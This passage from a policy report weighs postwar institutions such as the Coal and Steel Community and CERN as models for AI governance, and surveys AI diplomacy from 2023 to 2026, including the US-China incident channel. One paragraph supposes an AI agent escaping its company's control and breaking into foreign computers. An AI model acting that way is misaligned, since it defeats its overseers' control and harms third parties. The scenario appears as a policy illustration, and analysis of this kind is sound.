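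France therefore offered to share control of the Ruhr when it expected to lose the control it had. The offer resembles the bargain Ikenberry describes, in which a state trades a fading advantage for lasting rules, though France was in a much weaker position than the United States had been in 1945.

West Germany, founded a year earlier, wanted to regain sovereignty. An international authority already decided how much of the Ruhr's coal and steel Germany had to export, and the occupying powers limited its steel output. In an Irish diplomatic memorandum, *M. Schuman's Proposals for a Franco-German Steel and Coal Commission*, Woods (1950) pointed out that the new body would appeal to Germany because it would have authority over France too. The German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, announced his support almost immediately. A year later, a British Foreign Office (1951) paper recommended ending the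 Ruhr authority and the steel limits once the new treaty was operating.

### Eleven days, then two years

Monnet sent his first outline to ministers on 28 April 1950, eleven days before Schuman's announcement. Few officials saw it, and nobody consulted the steel industry or told the British. According to Acheson's telegram, the French justified the secrecy as the only way to avoid "interminable delay".

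Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined the treaty talks that opened in Paris on 20 June. Britain stayed out because France wanted participants to accept the principle of a common authority first. Monnet had hoped for a treaty by the end of June, but the negotiations took ten months. The hardest question was what to do about the Ruhr steel companies, many of which owned coal mines and could get coal more easily than their foreign competitors. Monnet wanted them to sell the mines, and he wanted to abolish the joint agency that sold the Ruhr's coal.

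Adenauer resisted, so Monnet turned to John McCloy, the American high commissioner, who still had occupation powers over German industry. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (1996) argues that the Community began as a bargain between West Germany and the United States, not between West Germany and France. It adds that the restrictions on German companies later proved unenforceable and unnecessary. The Community thus worked even though France never got some of the protection it had fought for.

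The six governments signed the treaty on 18 April 1951. Ratification took longer than the negotiations had, and the treaty entered into force in July 1952. The High Authority started work in August under Monnet, and the common market opened for coal in February 1953 and for steel in May. Monnet had needed less than two weeks to win over the French cabinet, but getting from the declaration to a working market took almost three years.

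### Powers and checks

The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) gave the High Authority nine members, at most two from any country. They could not take instructions from governments, and they decided by majority vote. Their decisions bound companies directly.

| Subject | What the High Authority could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Charge companies a levy on their output, and borrow in order to lend to them | A levy above 1 per cent of average value needed two-thirds of the Council of ministers |
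| Prices | Make companies publish their prices, and set maximum or minimum prices | It had to consult the Council first, and minimum prices required a present or imminent crisis |
| Production | Set quotas in a "manifest crisis" | The Council had to agree |
| Investment | Demand companies' plans in advance, publish an opinion and offer loans | It could bar outside finance only if a project relied on forbidden subsidies or protection |
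| Information | Require figures from companies and check them | It had to protect business secrets |

The levy gave the High Authority an income that no government could cut off by withholding its contribution. A company with output worth $50 million would pay at most $500,000 a year. A company that hid information or knowingly gave false figures could be fined up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover. Governments had reason to want such fines, since Monnet had accused French steelmakers of submitting false output figures during the negotiations.

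When a proposal needed the Council's agreement, four of the six ministers usually had to approve it, including one from a country that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value. Only France and West Germany produced that much, so they could block a proposal together, but neither could do so alone. Some decisions, such as how to share out scarce supplies, required unanimity.

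Governments and companies could challenge the High Authority before a court of seven judges. An assembly of 78 members, drawn from the national parliaments, could dismiss the whole High Authority by a two-thirds vote but could not make laws.

In practice, governments kept control of the strongest power. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up, the High Authority asked to declare a manifest crisis, and the Council refused. The Council did agree to steel quotas in 1980, after the European Commission had taken over the High Authority's work.

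The Community also avoided the problem of who would go first, which had defeated the Baruch Plan, because the French and German industries came under the same rules at the same time. Cheating would have been less dangerous than in atomic energy, since a steel mill is hard to hide and Allied troops were still in Germany.

### American money and a common enemy

In June 1947 George Marshall, then US secretary of state, offered Europe aid if its governments agreed on a joint programme. Sixteen governments met in Paris that July and by September had requested $19 billion. American officials feared that the request would be little more than a shopping list, so they insisted that the Europeans commit to production programmes, stabilize their finances, lower trade barriers and create a permanent organization to coordinate the work (Congressional Research Service, *The Marshall Plan*, 2018).

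Each government then submitted a yearly programme to that organization, which recommended how to divide the aid. The total fell every year, so governments had to justify their claims to one another, and they bickered until they agreed on a formula. Congress approved the money only one year at a time, which gave the United States continuing influence.

Marshall Plan aid came to about $13.3 billion between April 1948 and June 1952, or $143 billion in 2017 dollars, and more than 90 per cent of it was grants. Britain received $3.2 billion, France $2.7 billion and West Germany $1.4 billion. The six future members of the Coal and Steel Community received just over half of the total. But according to *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*, it hardly exceeded 2.5 per cent of the recipients' national product, and the outcome was a largely protectionist bloc under French leadership, which Washington had not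 planned.

Historians cited by the Congressional Research Service believe that dividing the aid taught European governments habits of cooperation that led to the Coal and Steel Community. But in his memorandum, Monnet listed the aid organization among several bodies that had produced no concrete results, which gives some reason for doubt. The experience may have mattered partly as a warning, since the organization could act only with its members' unanimous agreement, a requirement the High Authority would not have.

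The United States applied more direct pressure over Germany's future. In October 1949, Dean Acheson asked France to take the lead in bringing West Germany into Western Europe (*Letter from Dean Acheson to Robert Schuman*, 1949). But he did not write the plan, and he told President Truman that it came "entirely on French initiative" (*The Secretary of State to the Acting Secretary of State*, 1950).

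In his memorandum, Monnet complained that the Cold War dominated officials' thinking. North Korea invaded South Korea five days after the treaty talks opened. The invasion made Western unity against the Soviet threat more urgent, but it also strengthened Germany's position in the talks, because the United States now wanted German soldiers.

### An army too far

France did not want Germany to have its own army again. In October 1950 it proposed putting German troops into a European army, and in May 1952 the same six governments signed a treaty to create a European Defence Community. West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified the treaty. The plan was abandoned after the French National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 on 30 August 1954 to end its debate without approving the treaty.

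The treaty would have required France to merge much of its own army with Germany's, while Britain kept its forces separate. French Communists opposed an army directed against the Soviet Union, and Charles de Gaulle's followers opposed giving up national control. The danger also seemed less pressing after Stalin died in March 1953 and the fighting in Korea stopped that July. American pressure did not help, although John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy if the treaty failed.

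West Germany joined NATO in May 1955 with the right to a national army, after promising not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. This allowed governments to rearm West Germany without pooling their armies.

The defeat of the defence treaty makes it hard to attribute the Coal and Steel Community to fear of the Soviet Union or American influence alone, because both were also behind the treaty. France was willing to share control of an industry that was struggling to compete, but not of its army. Governments that see frontier AI mainly as a source of military power will probably be just as reluctant to share control of it.

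### A laboratory with no military work

European physicists had an easier case to make. Many of their colleagues were leaving for the United States, and no European country could on its own match American accelerators. Niels Bohr, whose appeals for atomic control had failed, was among the scientists who lobbied for a joint laboratory. At a UNESCO conference in June 1950, the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a resolution supporting the idea, although the United States did not join the laboratory. Twelve states signed CERN's convention in July 1953, including West Germany, neutral Switzerland and communist Yugoslavia. The convention took effect in September 1954, and the first accelerator started up in 1957.

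Under the convention, CERN has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income. Each member sends two delegates to the governing council, one for its government and one for its scientists, but has a single vote, and most decisions need only a simple majority (Elliot Jones, in *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance*, Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024).

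Large contributors can accept equal votes because CERN does not regulate anything in their countries. It also needs no inspectors, because its members can fall behind on their payments but have no particle physics programmes to hide.

### Two versions of a CERN for AI

The name "CERN for AI" covers two quite different projects. One is an international laboratory for safety research, which Jones discusses in detail. It would need large data centres and privileged access to companies' best models. It could then develop safety tests and datasets that companies have too little commercial reason to produce. But its researchers would depend on companies for information and might prefer to work where the most capable models are. Giving the laboratory copies of those models could also make them easier to steal.

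Jones doubts that such a body would be as easy to found now as after the war, because most leading developers are in the United States and China. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, thinks like-minded, technologically advanced countries could run a research centre more effectively than the UN could.

The other project is a European competitor to the American AI companies. *CERN for AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a budget of €35 billion over three years and makes trustworthy AI the core mission. The centre's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that competing with the leading companies by 2026 would probably take 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips on at most five linked campuses. The members would initially be European Union and associated states, with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada,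 according to the centre's *Building CERN for AI*.

These members would contribute money, researchers and sites, and would gain computing power and depend less on foreign companies. But €35 billion over three years is about €12 billion a year, only around 2 per cent of the $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the largest American technology companies will spend on compute in 2026.

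Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, object that the Commission's projects have little in common with CERN, which has a treaty, independence from industry, stable long-term funding and a single main site. Hoos and Irgens help lead a confederation of European AI laboratories that has long campaigned for a CERN for AI.

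The Commission's main project is a set of "AI gigafactories", very large computing sites. The Good Lobby reports that an informal call drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, although the fund is meant to support only five. Under the timetable, consortia had until 12 November 2026 to submit formal bids, and award decisions are due in early 2027. Unlike a particle accelerator, which physicists had to build in one place, chips can be divided among countries, so each government has a reason to want some at home. A Commission source told Science|Business that EU states would struggle to agree on a central site because AI is sensitive.

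CERN's openness would be even harder to copy. A laboratory that published everything it learned about building frontier models would help every competitor, and armies could use its general-purpose models whatever its founders intended. The Centre for Future Generations suggests tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology. Tiers may be sensible, but they would remove much of what made CERN easy to join.

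The United States and China would have little reason to join a laboratory designed to help others catch up with them. The laboratory could still succeed without them, as CERN did without the United States, but it would add a competitor to the AI race instead of slowing the race. A safety laboratory would need American cooperation because it would have to examine American models. American companies could provide access without their government becoming a member, though they could also withdraw it.

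### Could states pool compute as they pooled steel?

Europe already shares some public computing. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking brings together the European Commission, 35 states and three private partners to run supercomputers, according to *Compute for Good*. In February 2026 EuroHPC JU (2026) announced a competition to give one frontier AI project up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. But EuroHPC lacks the kind of authority over private data centres that the High Authority had over steel mills.

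A compute authority on the coal and steel model would let companies keep their chips, which would avoid the ownership problem that a Baruch Plan for AI would face. It could check companies' records, charge them a levy and require them to submit plans for large data centres in advance. With governments' consent, it could limit training in an emergency. A 1 per cent levy on the $670 billion of American spending would raise $6.7 billion a year, several times CERN's annual budget.

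Such an authority would regulate little without the United States and China, even if every other country joined. According to figures Gomes cites, the two have about 90 per cent of the AI computing power in large clusters.

A bargain like the one over the Ruhr might attract China. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, much as the Allies limited German steel production. Washington could offer to relax those restrictions in return for joint supervision of large data centres in both countries. It would have the most reason to make this offer if it expected China to produce comparable chips soon anyway, just as France expected to lose control over German steel.

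But the United States would have to accept the same supervision, and its companies have far more to lose than French steelmakers did in 1950. Also, no outside power has as much influence over the United States and China as the United States had over France and West Germany. McCloy could press Adenauer to accept a settlement because American troops were occupying part of West Germany and American aid was supporting both countries.

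## International cooperation on AI, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have held four AI summits, opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature, and created a scientific panel and a forum at the UN. China and the United States have each formed a group of partner countries, and in September 2026 they agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. None of these arrangements limits how capable an AI model anyone may build.

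### Four summits and a convention

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the first summit on AI safety in June 2023, and delegates met at Bletchley Park that November. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also supported an international report on the science of AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

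The summits then moved away from safety. France called its meeting in February 2025 an "action" summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration. India called the New Delhi meeting of February 2026 an "impact" summit. It founded no organization and produced no treaty, so it did not become the Bretton Woods that Bindra had hoped for. The summits have no permanent staff, and each host sets the agenda. This makes a summit quick to arrange, but it also lets each host drop the previous host's priorities.

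The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, set up a committee in 2019 to prepare a convention on AI, adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. The convention requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each party can decide how to deal with other companies. It leaves out national defence, and governments need not apply it to their national security work. Parties report to one another on what they have done, and there are no inspectors.

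The convention enters into force after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council. It had not entered into force by the end of 2025, more than six years after the preparatory work began. Since the treaty needs so few ratifications and, unlike the ban on nuclear tests, cannot be blocked by a single country, the delay suggests that governments did not consider it urgent.

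### The UN's scientific panel

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a group of experts in October 2023 to advise on governing AI. In September 2024 the group recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and UN members agreed to create both in a declaration called the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly took until August 2025 to settle and adopt the terms for both. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

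The members come from all five of the UN's regional groups and serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their job is to assess existing research and report every year. Their mandate, like the Chicago Convention, excludes military uses.

The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel found roughly 75 per cent of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and about 15 per cent in China, much the same concentration as Gomes reports. These figures leave out the smaller clusters that inspectors would also have to find under a limit on training.

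The panel also reported that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. At that rate, agents would complete tasks roughly three to six times as long by May 2027, when the panel's next report is due to inform a UN meeting. The panel acknowledges that governments need scientific evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act.

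The chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicize the panel's work. That was probably wise for a body that the United States had opposed, but it leaves others to turn the findings into rules. The panel also cannot compel companies or governments to give it information. At a meeting that Tanner and colleagues organized in July, participants complained that outsiders can learn little about how the leading companies manage risk internally beyond what the companies publish.

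Even so, a scientific report can influence governments that have not signed any agreement. Participants at the same meeting noted that Chinese AI law now uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk found in the international safety reports. This is some of the better evidence that the work begun at Bletchley has had an effect in China.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting. All 193 UN members could take part, alongside companies, researchers and campaign groups. They discussed AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety and human rights. Guterres called for a global system of governance and renewed his appeal for controls on autonomous weapons.

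Six months of consultations before the Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. Unlike the early International Atomic Energy Agency, the Dialogue can't attract governments with technology, because it has no chips, models or large fund to share.

The Dialogue also cannot make rules because it is a forum of the General Assembly, which itself cannot bind governments. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues point out that the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel's mandate runs for three years. If the Assembly does not renew the Dialogue, the panel will still be producing evidence after the forum meant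 to discuss it has ended.

Participants in the July discussion disagreed about whether Geneva had been a success. Some thought it had given governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America their first real chance to shape global rules for AI, while others found it too abstract. One compared the UN to the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating institutions that already exist. AI governance now looks like a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with none in charge of the others. But participants doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems.

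### Two groups, led from Shanghai and Washington

In Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies that autumn. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, two weeks after the Geneva meeting. In August, Chinese officials still described the organization as being set up, with Shanghai as its provisional headquarters.

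China presents the organization as a way to help other countries build their own AI rather than as an exclusive club. This offer matches what governments asked for in the UN consultations. However, participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues report saw few clear commitments in it, and noted that no Western country and few African ones had taken part. They also thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Countries can download those models without joining the organization, so the models give them little reason to accept its rules.

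The American group, Pax Silica, focuses mainly on supply chains for chips, AI and the minerals needed to make them. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the early members. At a second summit in Washington in June 2026, ten more members joined, bringing the total to 24: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement in favour of AI-led growth.

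In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. Even the maximum total of $150 million would be about 0.02 per cent of what the largest American technology companies are expected to spend on compute in 2026. The first is a system for tracking and speeding up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. Its stated purpose is faster trade, but it could eventually help governments track AI chips.

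Access to American models may matter more to Pax Silica's members than the money. According to Tanner and colleagues, many members want assurance that they will keep that access, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Ikenberry describes this fear of abandonment, but the Pax Silica declaration leaves the United States free to cut off any member.

A smaller group followed in November. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes an agreement among nine governments to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. Like Pax Silica, the agreement addresses dependence on a rival, but not the danger that a company in a partner country might build something it cannot control.

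Each group leaves out one of the two countries that together have most of the world's AI computing power, which would be a serious weakness if either group tried to limit frontier AI.

### Company heads at the leaders' table

France invited the heads of AI companies to the summit of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, in Évian on 15 to 17 June 2026. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce joined the national leaders for a working lunch on regulation, networks and infrastructure. In 1950, by contrast, Monnet kept the steel industry out of the planning for the coal and steel authority.

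Governments have good reason to consult the companies, which know far more about their models than officials do. But the outcome at Évian was modest. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one that called for AI systems suited to children's ages and joint action against AI-generated images of child abuse. They discussed sharing information about AI incidents but did not set up a system for it. Their texts also did not mention the G7's voluntary scheme for AI companies to report how they manage risk, which their ministers had updated only a month before. Altman made his proposal for a US-led forum after this meeting.

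Heads of government and company executives also sit together on the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency helped to launch in July. Its members, about 44 in all, include the presidents or prime ministers of several smaller countries and senior figures from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. The commission gives executives a hearing with governments and smaller countries access to companies that could invest in them, but members don't have to accept any new obligations.

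### Washington and Beijing resume talks

In November 2023 the United States and China agreed to hold formal talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. One reason may have been a mismatch between the delegations. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the American team as technical experts and the Chinese delegation as political and foreign policy officials. The clearest result came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

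The United States and China held no further official dialogue on AI for more than two years after Geneva, as Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Holding the session during the trade talks saved time because officials already had a schedule and knew one another, but it also meant that a trade dispute could interrupt the talks on AI safety.

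Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text said "in November 2026". The White House also called the subject "Super Intelligence", its new term for all AI. It said both sides had agreed to use this term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese text used the ordinary term for AI.

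The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They did not say publicly what counts as an AI incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

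Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The June 1963 agreement that created the hotline specified the cable's route in an annex, and the line was working about ten weeks later. A channel for AI is no harder to set up technically, but the two governments need to decide when to use it. If an American company lost control of an AI agent that was breaking into computers abroad, a prompt warning could help Chinese network operators defend themselves, and might stop China from mistaking the intrusion for a deliberate attack. But the warning would also reveal to a rival that the company's controls had failed, and perhaps which weakness the agent was using. Each government will be tempted to wait until it knows more, so agreeing in advance on which incidents require a warning would help more than a faster line.

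US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, set out his plans in a speech on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them. A week later, the exchange was still pending. Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen, but it remains unclear whether the promised separate working session on testing models took place.

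### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met on 19 November, during that year's summit of Asian and Pacific economies. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". China's foreign ministry reported that Xi had called on the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and that Trump had also called for cooperation on AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry did not describe any specific safety mechanism.

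At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, although he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also reports his warning that regulation could hamper innovation. American officials had drafted most of the postwar institutions, but now the United States, which had by far the most computing power, was arguing against global rules while its main rival, China, asked for more cooperation.

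Bessent made a more specific claim the next day. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called this one of the main achievements of the trip. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

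Bessent first described the agreement as applying to "any military decisions", and then to "major military actions" and operations. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first version, but it might not break the second, because a human had launched the operation. The Chinese foreign ministry's general language about human control fits either version. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

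BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further and reports an agreement to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. This claim deserves caution. The Chinese ministry described no mechanism, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Bessent's remarks about chips help to explain why the United States offered so little. He described Nvidia's H200, still the best AI chip that China could buy under licence, as second-tier, and he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. A government that expects to stay ahead for years has much less reason to offer joint supervision than France had in 1950. If Bessent is wrong about how far behind China is, the best time to make such an offer may already be passing.

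### Dates, duties and checks

Governments have moved quickly when they only had to agree to meet, but the process that would create legal duties has taken the longest so far.

| Initiative | First step | Agreed or signed | In operation | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | June 2023 | November 2023 | November 2023 | None |
| Council of Europe convention | 2019 | September 2024 | Not in force at the end of 2025 | Binds parties once in force |
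| UN Scientific Panel | October 2023 | August 2025 | First report in July 2026 | Advice only |
| UN Global Dialogue | October 2023 | August 2025 | First session in July 2026 | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2025 | July 2026 | Still being set up in August 2026 | Founding agreement signed |
| Pax Silica | December 2025 | December 2025 | Bids for projects invited in July 2026 | None |
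| US-China dialogue | May 2026 | September 2026 | First session in September 2026 | Political promise |
| US-China incident channel | September 2026 | September 2026 | Operating details not public in mid-November | Political promise |

The UN panel's first report and the Dialogue's first session each came 33 months after the appointment of the expert group. The International Monetary Fund's Articles entered into force about four years after White's first outline, but they created an organization with far stronger powers.

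Political promises can still be useful. No general wants software to start a war by mistake, so each army has its own reasons to keep humans in charge, and a promise to do what both sides already prefer may hold without inspectors. It will be harder to keep if one side believes that the other's weapons react faster because no human has to approve each shot. Neither side could easily check, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether an officer approved a strike, or had only two seconds to read the computer's recommendation.

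The closest thing to outside checking of frontier models is in the United States, and it is voluntary. In May 2026 a government testing centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to models before release, but ruled out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the government will use this access for testing. In September the White House obtained voluntary commitments from six companies. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI by 16 months.

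An aviation-style body would therefore have little to certify in the United States, where the leading companies are based. A Chinese official who wanted to know whether an American model was safe would have to trust the company's own report, or a voluntary test whose results the American government might not share.

Bessent's plan to compare testing methods could begin to change this. If American and Chinese experts agreed on how to test whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, for example, each government could run the same test on its own companies' models. The governments could later exchange results, and perhaps repeat some of each other's tests, without handing over the models. They would have to agree on what to keep secret, because people may also learn from a good test how to attack a grid.

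Both governments would also need agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorize action. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without them, "leader-level endorsement produces a channel rather than a process". At Dumbarton Oaks, officials had worked out most of the plan for the United Nations before their leaders settled the voting rule. The two governments' leaders met three times in 2026, but their officials have not yet published a definition of an AI incident.

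## Does the postwar record carry over to AI?

Governments have now spent almost as long on AI diplomacy as the founders of the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund took to go from first plans to entry into force. In the table, planning begins when a government or an organized group first worked on the scheme, and that date is sometimes a matter of judgement.

| Case | Planning begins | Formal proposal | Signature | Entry into force | First real operation | Outcome |
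|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | 1915 | February 1919 | June 1919 | January 1920 | 1920 | Settled small disputes, failed against great powers |
| Naval treaty | 1921 | November 1921 | February 1922 | August 1923 | 1923 | Battleship limits held until the end of 1936 |
| International Monetary Fund | December 1941 | April 1943 | July 1944 (final act) | December 1945 | March 1947 | Fixed exchange rates ended by 1973, Fund survives |
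| United Nations | 1942 | October 1944 | June 1945 | October 1945 | January 1946 | Survives, but vetoes often block the Council |
| International Trade Organization | 1942 | December 1945 | March 1948 | Never | Never | Governments used the GATT instead |
| Civil aviation | 1943 | March 1944 | December 1944 | April 1947 | June 1945 (interim body) | Common safety standards, few shared commercial rights |
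| Atomic Development Authority | January 1946 | June 1946 | Never | Never | Never | Soviet bomb test in August 1949 |
| Coal and steel | April 1950 | May 1950 | April 1951 | July 1952 | February 1953 | Worked, and led to the European Union |
| CERN | 1950 | June 1950 | July 1953 | September 1954 | 1957 | Still runs |
| European Defence Community | October 1950 | October 1950 | May 1952 | Never | Never | French Assembly dropped it in August 1954 |
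| International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953 | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | Early 1960s (inspections) | Inspectors work in more than 180 countries |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | August 1967 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 1970s (inspections) | Nine nuclear-armed states today |
| AI: Council of Europe convention | 2019 | May 2024 (text) | September 2024 | Not by the end of 2025 | Awaits entry into force | No inspectors, wide exceptions |
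| AI: UN panel and Dialogue | October 2023 | September 2024 | No treaty | No treaty | July 2026 | Advice and discussion |
| AI: US-China talks | May 2026 | May 2026 | No treaty | No treaty | September 2026 | Political promises |
| AI: limit on frontier models | 2023 | Private drafts only | None | None | None | Governments have not opened negotiations |

Nine of the twelve earlier schemes came into force, typically about four years after planning began. The naval treaty and the coal and steel treaty each took just over two years, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took twelve years.

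Nearly all nine institutions had a detailed draft before most governments arrived to negotiate, and most had strong American support, but so did the three that never started. Officials had worked on the trade charter for years, the consultants' report on atomic energy was one of the most careful plans of the period, and the United States pressed France hard to ratify the defence treaty. Preparation and American backing may have been necessary for some of the successes, but they cannot explain why these three failed.

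A better explanation is that each failed scheme asked an indispensable country to give up something valuable before it got a matching benefit, or without one. The Soviet Union would have opened its uranium mines and plants while the United States still had bombs. France would have merged much of its army with Germany's while Britain kept its own. American businesses thought the trade charter would open their home market and leave foreign markets full of exceptions. By contrast, the naval treaty cut the three largest fleets together, and the coal and steel treaty put French and German companies under the same rules on the same day.

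Two of the three failed schemes also lacked enough support in the legislature of the country that proposed them. President Truman could not get the trade charter through Congress, and the French government could not get its plan for a European army through the National Assembly. The US Senate also rejected membership of the League, which went ahead without the United States. An American president who wanted an AI treaty would therefore have to persuade the Senate as well as the Chinese government. Congress approved the Fund through ordinary legislation, which needs fewer Senate votes than a treaty, and it might be able to approve an AI agreement the same way.

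Hindsight makes it easy to decide which country was indispensable and what it stood to lose, but in 1946, at least, the planners already knew that an atomic authority would be pointless without the Soviet Union.

### One dominant power

Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?* puts the American share of world output at almost 50 per cent just after the Second World War and slightly less than a quarter now. The United States paid for much of the agreement it obtained in the 1940s, through a loan to Britain, contributions to the International Monetary Fund and Marshall aid. With about half its former share of the world economy, it could not buy as much agreement today even if it wanted to.

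Backovsky and Bryson (2023) think the United States is still strong enough to lead. They compare its advantages in AI with its early lead in nuclear technology. About three-quarters of large-scale AI computing power is in the United States, which supports their view. They argue that American leadership and a legitimate international agency made each other possible, so they want the United States to lead on AI without monopolizing it.

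But computing power buys less agreement than dollars did, because a government that loses access to American models can download capable Chinese ones.

The cases do not show that agreement needs one dominant power. The United States and the Soviet Union sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty as rivals, and a weakened France proposed the coal and steel authority, although American pressure on Germany helped. States have also made treaties without the great powers. GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026) describes a meeting at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy where participants looked for lessons in initiatives such as the ban on landmines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. A ban on dangerous AI without those three countries would not cover most of the companies able to build it.

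A dominant power can make agreement easier for everyone else, but only if it supports the agreement. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026, and President Trump rejected global regulation in November. Such positions can change. Backovsky and Bryson point out that the Reagan administration rejected an international scientific body on climate in 1985, but officials persuaded it to help found one three years later. The officials won its support by building on two existing UN bodies, one for weather and one for the environment. The precedent is encouraging for scientific advice but much less so for limits on AI, because the climate panel did not restrict American companies.

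### A shared catastrophe

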